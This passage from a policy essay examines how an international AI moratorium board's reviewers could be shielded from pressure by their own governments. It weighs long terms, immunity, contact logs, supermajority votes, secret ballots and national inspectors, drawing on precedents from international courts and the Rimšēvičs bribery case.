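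The leading AI powers would also have to let foreign reviewers judge their most valuable projects. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council have nuclear weapons and do not have to submit them to IAEA inspection. The chemical weapons treaty is more encouraging, because OPCW inspectors verified the destruction of the declared US and Russian stockpiles. But both countries had already decided they could do without those weapons, and neither has decided that about AI.

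An AI board would have one advantage in having members from rival states. If Weller went easy on the drug model, the reviewer from the rival state would have a strong reason to look for the fault she had overlooked, and Weller would do the same with the rival's application. This should catch crude favouritism, but only if both reviewers see the same evidence, which secrecy law may prevent. It would not help if their governments had agreed to approve each other's runs.

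A state that wants the moratorium to last also has a reason to leave reviewers alone, since a scandal could end it. Whether that reason is enough depends on the chance of exposure. Suppose the state gains G if its pressure stays secret and loses L if the pressure becomes public. If the chance of exposure is p, the state gains on average from pressure when (1 − p) × G is greater than p × L. If p is 50%, the state does better to hold back when L is larger than G. If p is 10%, L has to be more than nine times G. A false FLOP count is much easier to expose than a slightly generous safety estimate, so a government could reasonably decide to leave the count alone and press its reviewer on the estimate.

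This calculation treats the state as a single actor, but different parts of a government have different interests. An industry ministry that wants the drug model would get most of the credit for it, while the whole country would suffer if the moratorium collapsed. Weller's best protection at home may therefore be another ministry, perhaps the one that negotiated the agreement and does not want to lose it over a single training run.

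## Which rules would make pressure on AI reviewers harder?

Joan Weller can't count on another ministry to restrain the one that wants the drug model. The drafters of an AI treaty could add eight rules, each of which would take away one of her government's ways of pressuring her or make it riskier to use. All of the rules have drawbacks, and most have precedents.

| Safeguard | Lever it weakens | Main cost | Precedent |
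|---|---|---|---|
| Single long term | Refusal to renominate | A poor or out-of-date reviewer stays for years | Judges of the European Court of Human Rights since 2010 |
| No secondment | Promotion and recall | Fewer candidates | The UN's removal of nearly all government-paid staff by 1999 |
| Guaranteed income afterwards | Threats about the next job | Money | Pensions for judges of the International Court of Justice |
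| Residence abroad with family | Arrest, travel bans, and harm to spouse and children | Uprooted families, and more power for the host state | Most headquarters staff of international organisations |
| Full immunity at home | Prosecution and arrest | Slower trials of real criminals | Judges of the European Court of Human Rights |
| Logged contacts with governments | Private calls | Less frank advice | Formal hearings of American federal agencies |
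| No vote on one's own state's runs | Pressure to approve a home run | The board loses the member who knows the applicant best | The UN's Human Rights Committee |
| Suspended applications | The gain from any pressure | Harm to companies, and a motive for false reports | American federal agencies again |

### Her term, her pay and her next job

A single long term removes the threat of non-renewal, and studies of the European Court of Human Rights suggest that judges decide differently without that threat. But a reviewer's knowledge of AI goes out of date quickly. Staggered terms would help. If the seven reviewers served seven years each, one seat would go every year to someone with recent experience of large training runs.

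A long term doesn't protect officials if governments can end it early, as they did with José Bustani. Neither draft agreement would prevent this from happening again. The agreement by Scher and colleagues lets the Executive Council recall the Director-General, and the version from If Anyone Builds It lets the council do so by a two-thirds vote. Neither text lists grounds for a recall. A treaty should adopt the test from the Bustani judgment and apply it to reviewers as well as to the head of the organisation.

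A ban on secondment ends the ministry's control over reviewers' promotion and recall. But on its own it could make reviewers more anxious about work, because someone who has resigned from a national laboratory has no job to return to. The ban therefore needs to come with a guaranteed income.

The board could pay each reviewer $400,000 a year and, when she leaves, two more years' salary on condition that she takes no job with a government or an AI company in that time. With one departure a year, the extra salary would cost $800,000 annually, less than the price of 32 of Nvidia's H100 chips in 2025. It would make a threat of unemployment much weaker but would do less against a generous job offer, since the ministry could promise her a post that starts in the third year.

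The reviewer's payment must also be safe from governments she has offended. The Statute of the International Court of Justice forbids cutting a judge's salary during the term and provides for pensions. In the MIRI agreement, the members of the Executive Council fund the regular budget and must agree on it unanimously, so either the United States or China could hold up a payment to a reviewer it disliked. The organisation could avoid this by setting the money aside when the reviewer takes office. The fifteen-member version spreads the cost over all member states, on a scale derived from the UN's, which would also make the money harder to block.

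### Living abroad, and immunity for the household

Turkish police arrested the judge Aydın Sefa Akay at home, where his tribunal had its judges work. To reduce this risk, an AI board could require reviewers and their households to live near its headquarters. A government can refuse to let a family leave, as China already can with its leading AI experts, so a reviewer's term should start only once the whole household has arrived.

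Moving to the host state is a lot to ask of a family. Weller's husband would have to give up his teaching post, and some good candidates would decline. Her parents would stay behind, and she could hardly agree not to visit them for seven years, though each visit would put her within her government's reach. Meng Hongwei was safe in France until he flew to China. The rule also gives the host state power over all seven reviewers at once, because it controls their visas, schools and policing. The United States, China and any other country with large training runs to protect would therefore be bad hosts.

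Immunity can provide some of the protection that distance can't. The Council of Europe's *Sixth Protocol to the General Agreement on Privileges and Immunities* (1996) gives diplomatic immunities to every judge of the European Court of Human Rights and to the judge's spouse and minor children. The UN does this only for its most senior officials. A similar rule would cover Weller's husband, but not her parents or brother.

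The Sixth Protocol contains no exception for a judge's own state, but it grants these immunities "in accordance with international law", which leaves room for Turkey's argument about diplomats in their home country. An AI treaty should state expressly that reviewers' immunities apply in their own states, and it should allow no reservations to that rule.

States may be slow to grant immunities even when they accept the principle. When Britain ratified the Sixth Protocol in November 2001, it reserved the right not to apply the immunities to spouses and children until it had passed the necessary legislation. It withdrew this reservation for the United Kingdom itself only in 2006, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Sixth Protocol to the General Agreement on Privileges and Immunities*. A delay of over four years would be too long for a moratorium, so states should pass their laws before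 they nominate anyone.

Two other parts of the Protocol are worth copying. It bars states from delaying or censoring judges' official correspondence, which would have helped Dumitru Mazilu, whose telegrams from the UN never arrived. It also lets only the full court waive a judge's immunity. On Weller's board, the equivalent would be a vote of her six colleagues. Unlike the Director-General, they do not depend on her government for a second term.

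Full immunity is also the safeguard most likely to protect a guilty person. The judges of the European Court have much the same duty to waive a colleague's immunity as the UN Secretary-General has for UN staff. But they may be slow to believe that a colleague is guilty, and prosecutors may not want to show them the evidence.

### The central bank governor whom Latvia suspended

A court with binding powers could help a reviewer whose own state has stopped her from working. Such a court in the European Union has used those powers to help a central banker, though his case also shows their possible drawbacks.

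As governor of the Bank of Latvia, Ilmārs Rimšēvičs also had a seat and a vote on the Governing Council of the European Central Bank (ECB), like the other central bank governors in the euro area. On 19 February 2018, Latvia's anti-corruption office, which suspected him of taking bribes, barred him from his duties, required him to pay a surety and forbade him to leave the country without permission. The suspension left Latvia without a vote at the ECB's policy meetings, as Reuters' *Latvia violated EU law in removing ECB policymaker, court rules* reported.

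Ilmārs Rimšēvičs, the governor of Latvia's central bank, and the ECB both sued Latvia. EU law protects national central bank governors from arbitrary removal and lets them go directly to the EU's Court of Justice. Smits explains in *A National Measure Annulled by the European Court of Justice* that people who challenge a national measure under EU law must usually go to a national court instead, which can then ask the EU court how to interpret the law.

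On 26 February 2019, in its first case of this kind, the Court of Justice of the European Union annulled Latvia's suspension of its central bank governor. According to the Court's *The Court annuls the decision suspending the Governor of the Central Bank* (2019), the judges held that even a temporary ban on working counts as removal from office, and that Latvia could impose one only if there were "sufficient indications" of serious misconduct. They accepted that an investigation may make a suspension necessary, for example to keep the suspect from obstructing it. But Latvia's written arguments included no evidence of bribery, and neither did the documents it sent after the Court's president asked at the hearing for those behind the decision.

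The judges annulled only the ban on Rimšēvičs performing his duties. They did not decide whether he was guilty or interfere with the investigation. The EU's highest court later ruled that he had no immunity from prosecution for corruption, as Central Banking's *Former Latvian governor must face prosecution, court rules* reported. Latvia could therefore put him on trial, but it had to show some evidence to keep him out of office.

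A Latvian court convicted former central bank governor Rimšēvičs on 20 December 2023. It sentenced him to six years in prison and banned him from public office for five, according to Central Banking's *Latvian ex-governor Rimšēvičs sentenced to six years in prison*. An appeal court upheld the verdict on 1 September 2026, and he still denies the charges, according to Daily Baltic's *Appeals court upholds prison sentences in Rimšēvičs bribery case* (2026).

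LA.LV's *Apgabaltiesa negroza pirmās instances spriedumu bijušā Latvijas Bankas prezidenta Rimšēviča un būvuzņēmēja* gives the prosecutor's account of the bribes. A shareholder of a Latvian bank wanted help with the country's financial regulator, and in 2010 he offered Rimšēvičs a paid holiday in Kamchatka, in Russia's far east. In 2012 Rimšēvičs demanded 500,000 euros, half before the regulator's decision and half after, but received only the first half because he had not fully delivered. His help included advice on how to answer the regulator's questions. Rimšēvičs told the appeal court that nobody had proved when, where or for what anyone had paid him. An AI reviewer who secretly coached a company on how to answer the board would be corrupt in much the same way.

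To protect a bank's independence, a court allowed a man to return to office, and other judges later convicted him of taking bribes. The first court was still right on the evidence it had. "Sufficient indications" is a low standard, and Latvia might well have met it by sharing some of the evidence its prosecutors later used. Ruling the other way would have let any government remove a voting member by announcing an investigation.

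This drawback would be more serious on an AI board, where a bribed reviewer might help approve an unsafe run in the months before anyone stopped her. The Latvian ruling also took a year, a third of a three-year term. A better rule would give the court thirty days to decide and let a substitute from an uninvolved state vote in the meantime. The substitute would prevent a government from gaining an empty seat, although the government would still have removed its reviewer for a month.

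EU members let an international court annul their officials' orders. The United States and China would be unlikely to agree to that, but they might accept a narrower rule under which a national suspension has no effect on a reviewer's seat unless the court finds sufficient indications of serious misconduct. The court would then decide only who sits on the board. The same test could apply to waivers of immunity, so prosecutors would know what they had to show.

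### Logged calls and suspended applications

A log of contacts would make it harder for governments to pressure reviewers privately, the method that leaves the fewest traces. Weller would have a day to record any approach from a government about an application, and the ministry would have to do the same. If only one side reported a call, the board would have a reason to ask why. The MIRI agreement already requires a similar log of when the technical body's staff open a state's training data.

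Governments would object that they sometimes need to discuss secrets with the board. For records of decisions at AI companies, *Who Can Say No?* suggests a compromise: the contents of a record may be secret, but never its existence. If the log followed this rule, the public could learn that a ministry called on a certain day, while only the board's registry kept the details. Logging may still lead officials to stop giving reviewers frank and useful advice. A ministry can also get around the log by speaking through Weller's old colleagues, so the duty should cover anyone who approaches her on a government's behalf.

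American law has a similar rule for formal hearings. It bans private approaches from interested outsiders, and federal agencies must put any that occur on the public record. If a party to the case made an improper approach, the agency may require it to show why it should not lose the case as a result. In 1993 a federal appeals court held that the ban covered even the president and his staff. Environmental groups had alleged that the White House pressed some members of a seven-member committee, which can exempt projects from the Endangered Species Act, to approve timber sales.

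An AI treaty could go further and automatically suspend an application once an independent panel finds that the applicant's government applied pressure. This would unfairly penalize the applicant for its government's actions, but it would also give the applicant a strong reason to tell the government not to interfere. *Who Can Say No?* points out that stock exchanges halt trading at a level fixed in advance so that nobody has to make the decision in a panic. The treaty should fix the trigger and length of a suspension for the same reason. Otherwise, other states would have to vote to punish a powerful government in the middle of a quarrel with it.

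If a state has a 10% chance of being exposed, a penalty will deter it only if the loss is more than nine times the gain, as calculated in the previous section. If only the drug model were suspended, the state would lose no more than it hoped to gain. If a log raised the chance of exposure to 30%, a loss of about two and a third times the gain would be enough. Suspending all the state's pending applications could impose a loss that large if several were about as valuable as the drug model.

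That broader penalty is also the only kind that deters pressure to refuse a rival's run. If Weller's ministry pressed her to block the rival's model, suspending that model would give the ministry what it wanted.

False reports are the main danger. A reviewer who dislikes an application could invent a call, and a rival intelligence service could fake one. The panel should therefore need more than one person's word before it suspends anything, though this would leave some real pressure unpunished. A reviewer's word alone should still be enough to protect her from retaliation.

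### How many votes should an exemption need?

A board can also limit the damage when pressure succeeds. For illustration, suppose seven reviewers vote independently, and each unpressured reviewer approves an unsafe run with probability 0.3 and a sound run with probability 0.7. The table gives the chance that the board approves each kind of run.

| | Four votes needed | Five votes needed |
|---|---|---|
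| Unsafe run, nobody under pressure | 12.6% | 2.9% |
| Unsafe run, one reviewer forced to approve | 25.6% | 7.0% |
| Unsafe run, two reviewers forced to approve | 47.2% | 16.3% |
| Sound run, nobody under pressure | 87.4% | 64.7% |
| Sound run, one reviewer forced to refuse | 74.4% | 42.0% |

If a run needs four of seven votes, a government that forces one reviewer to approve it needs only three of the other six, which doubles the chance that an unsafe run goes ahead. Requiring five votes makes that chance lower, even with one reviewer under government control, than it is under the four-vote rule with none.

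Under the stricter rule, the board would refuse more than a third of sound runs even without any pressure, and a rival that controlled one reviewer could push approval below one half. If the board sees equal numbers of sound and unsafe applications and nobody is under pressure, moving from four votes to five prevents about 10 approvals of unsafe runs per hundred but loses about 23 approvals of sound runs per hundred. The change is then worthwhile only if a wrong approval does more than about 2.3 times as much harm as a wrong refusal.

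Pressure makes the stricter rule more attractive. If the applicant's government always forces one reviewer to approve, raising the threshold to five votes blocks about 19 more of every hundred unsafe runs and about 19 more of every hundred sound ones. Five votes are then better as long as a wrong approval is worse than a wrong refusal, as supporters of a moratorium presumably believe. The US Endangered Species Committee also requires five of its seven votes to grant an exemption.

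Real reviewers do not vote independently, because they read the same file, persuade one another, and in some cases come from allied states. Their mistakes would tend to coincide, so both rules would probably let through more unsafe runs than the table shows.

### Should Weller vote on her own country's model?

If reviewers could not vote on their own state's runs, pressing Weller over the drug model would be much less useful. The UN's Human Rights Committee, which examines complaints against states, keeps its members out of complaints against their own country. The European Court of Human Rights instead includes the judge from the country concerned, because it values that judge's knowledge of national law. Weller could still share what she knows by answering questions about her country's laboratory in a recorded meeting and leaving before the vote.

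The board would need a substitute for a reviewer who steps aside. If no one replaced her and an exemption still took four votes, her absence would have the same effect as a refusal. In the example, approval of sound runs would fall from 87.4% to 74.4%. A substitute from an uninvolved country would bring it back to 87.4%.

Under this rule, Weller could still vote on the rival's application. Drafters could also bar American and Chinese reviewers from voting on the other country's runs. Both governments would dislike losing a say over the runs they care about most, but under the MIRI agreement they would keep their vetoes on the Executive Council.

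### Secret votes and the judicial trilemma

If Weller's government can't find out how she voted, it can't reliably reward or punish her for her vote. Secret voting also protects a reviewer who agrees to her ministry's demands on the telephone and then votes honestly, since she can tell the ministry that she did her best. But it makes bias harder to detect too.

*The Judicial Trilemma* (2017), by the American scholars Jeffrey Dunoff and Mark Pollack, argues that an international court can't maximise independence, accountability and transparency at the same time. Accountability here chiefly means that governments can review a judge's record, for example when they decide on reappointment. Transparency means that outsiders can see how each judge voted. If a court has both, a government can punish a judge for a vote it dislikes, and the judge loses independence.

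A court can give up independence, accountability or transparency. The EU's Court of Justice gives judges renewable terms but keeps their individual votes secret. The European Court of Human Rights publishes judges' separate opinions but limits them to a single term. The International Court of Justice has both published votes and renewable terms, so its judges are the most exposed to pressure from their governments. Dunoff and Pollack would put independence first and usually combine it with transparency, much as the European Court of Human Rights does.

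Dunoff and Pollack's argument drew several replies. De Búrca (2017) recounts in *Introduction to Symposium on Jeffrey L. Dunoff and Mark A. Pollack* that Gleider Hernández found the trilemma too American, selective and detached from context, and wanted to add a court's collective authority as a fourth consideration. Another factor raised in the symposium was whether judges have immunity and how far it extends.

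If reviewers serve a single term, a government can't punish a published vote by blocking reappointment, but Weller's government could still withdraw her clearance or send tax inspectors to her brother. The United States imposed sanctions on judges of the International Criminal Court within days of a vote, although it had no say in their reappointment. An AI board would therefore need secret votes even if its members served single terms.

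Whether a reviewer's vote stays secret depends on what the board publishes. In the earlier example of an unsafe run that needs four votes, suppose a government believes its reviewer has a 70% chance of refusing. If it learns only that the board refused, it should raise that figure to about 74%, so it learns almost nothing about her vote. If the board announces that it refused by seven votes to none, the government knows that she voted to refuse. The board should therefore publish its decision and its reasons, but no vote count.

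The trilemma is also less strict if individual votes are disclosed in stages. An outside auditor could see them immediately and check them for bias, and the public could see them ten years after a reviewer leaves. A government might still resent a vote by then, but it would be too late to influence the reviewer's decisions. The drawback is that the public would learn of a biased reviewer only long after her vote had counted.

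### Openly national inspectors

All these rules try to keep reviewers independent of their governments. The MIRI agreement takes the opposite approach at training sites, where an American and a Chinese inspector must both consent to a run in writing. Read literally, its Article IV requires this for exempted runs too, so the drug model would need the inspectors' consent as well as the technical body's.

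Under this design, governments do not have to trust a stranger's oath, because each relies on its own expert. Weller's government has no reason to threaten an inspector who already works for it, and the other inspector is backed by a powerful state. Arresting an inspector would gain nothing either, since training can't begin if a signature is missing. *Who Can Say No?* compares this to a rocket launch, which any station can hold with a single "no-go".

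Rivals have also inspected each other before. The United States and the Soviet Union let each other's inspectors into their missile sites under a 1987 treaty, and a later arms treaty, START I, led to hundreds of inspections in its first few years. Scher and colleagues argue that parallel national checks give each side the assurance it needs with the least loss of autonomy. But those inspectors counted and measured weapons that the two sides had already agreed to limit, and did not decide whether the other side could have something new.

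The AI inspectors' main task, checking that the code uses only approved techniques, is also factual. But Article IV does not limit their refusals to that ground or require them to give reasons. The Chinese inspector could block an American run simply because it would help the United States, and the American inspector could do the same to a Chinese run. Other countries would have no inspector. A French company would have to show its training code to inspectors from two rival countries, who may not take away any data but will remember what they read. The fifteen-member version avoids this by leaving reviews to the agency's own staff, who keep a declared run confidential unless they find a violation.

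We can use the voting example to compare the two designs. Suppose each inspector, when his government leaves him free to judge, is as accurate as a reviewer, and each government controls one person on the board.

| Who applies pressure? | Two national inspectors | Board, four votes needed | Board, five votes needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The applicant's government wants an unsafe run approved | 30% approval | 25.6% | 7.0% |
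| Both governments want an unsafe run approved | 100% | 47.2% | 16.3% |
| The rival government wants a sound run refused | 0% | 74.4% | 42.0% |

National inspectors offer no protection when the two governments trade approvals. The first row probably underrates them, because an inspector backed by a ministry's experts should make fewer mistakes than a lone reviewer. Greater accuracy would not help in the other two rows, where the inspector follows orders.

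The two designs can work together if each has a suitable task. Independent reviewers could decide, by five votes of seven, whether an exempted run is safe enough. National inspectors could then confirm that the code on the machines matches the application and uses approved techniques, and give written reasons if they refuse. An inspector who wanted to block a sound run would have to point to a specific fault that others could check. If the two governments made a deal, they would still have to win over three reviewers whom neither controlled.
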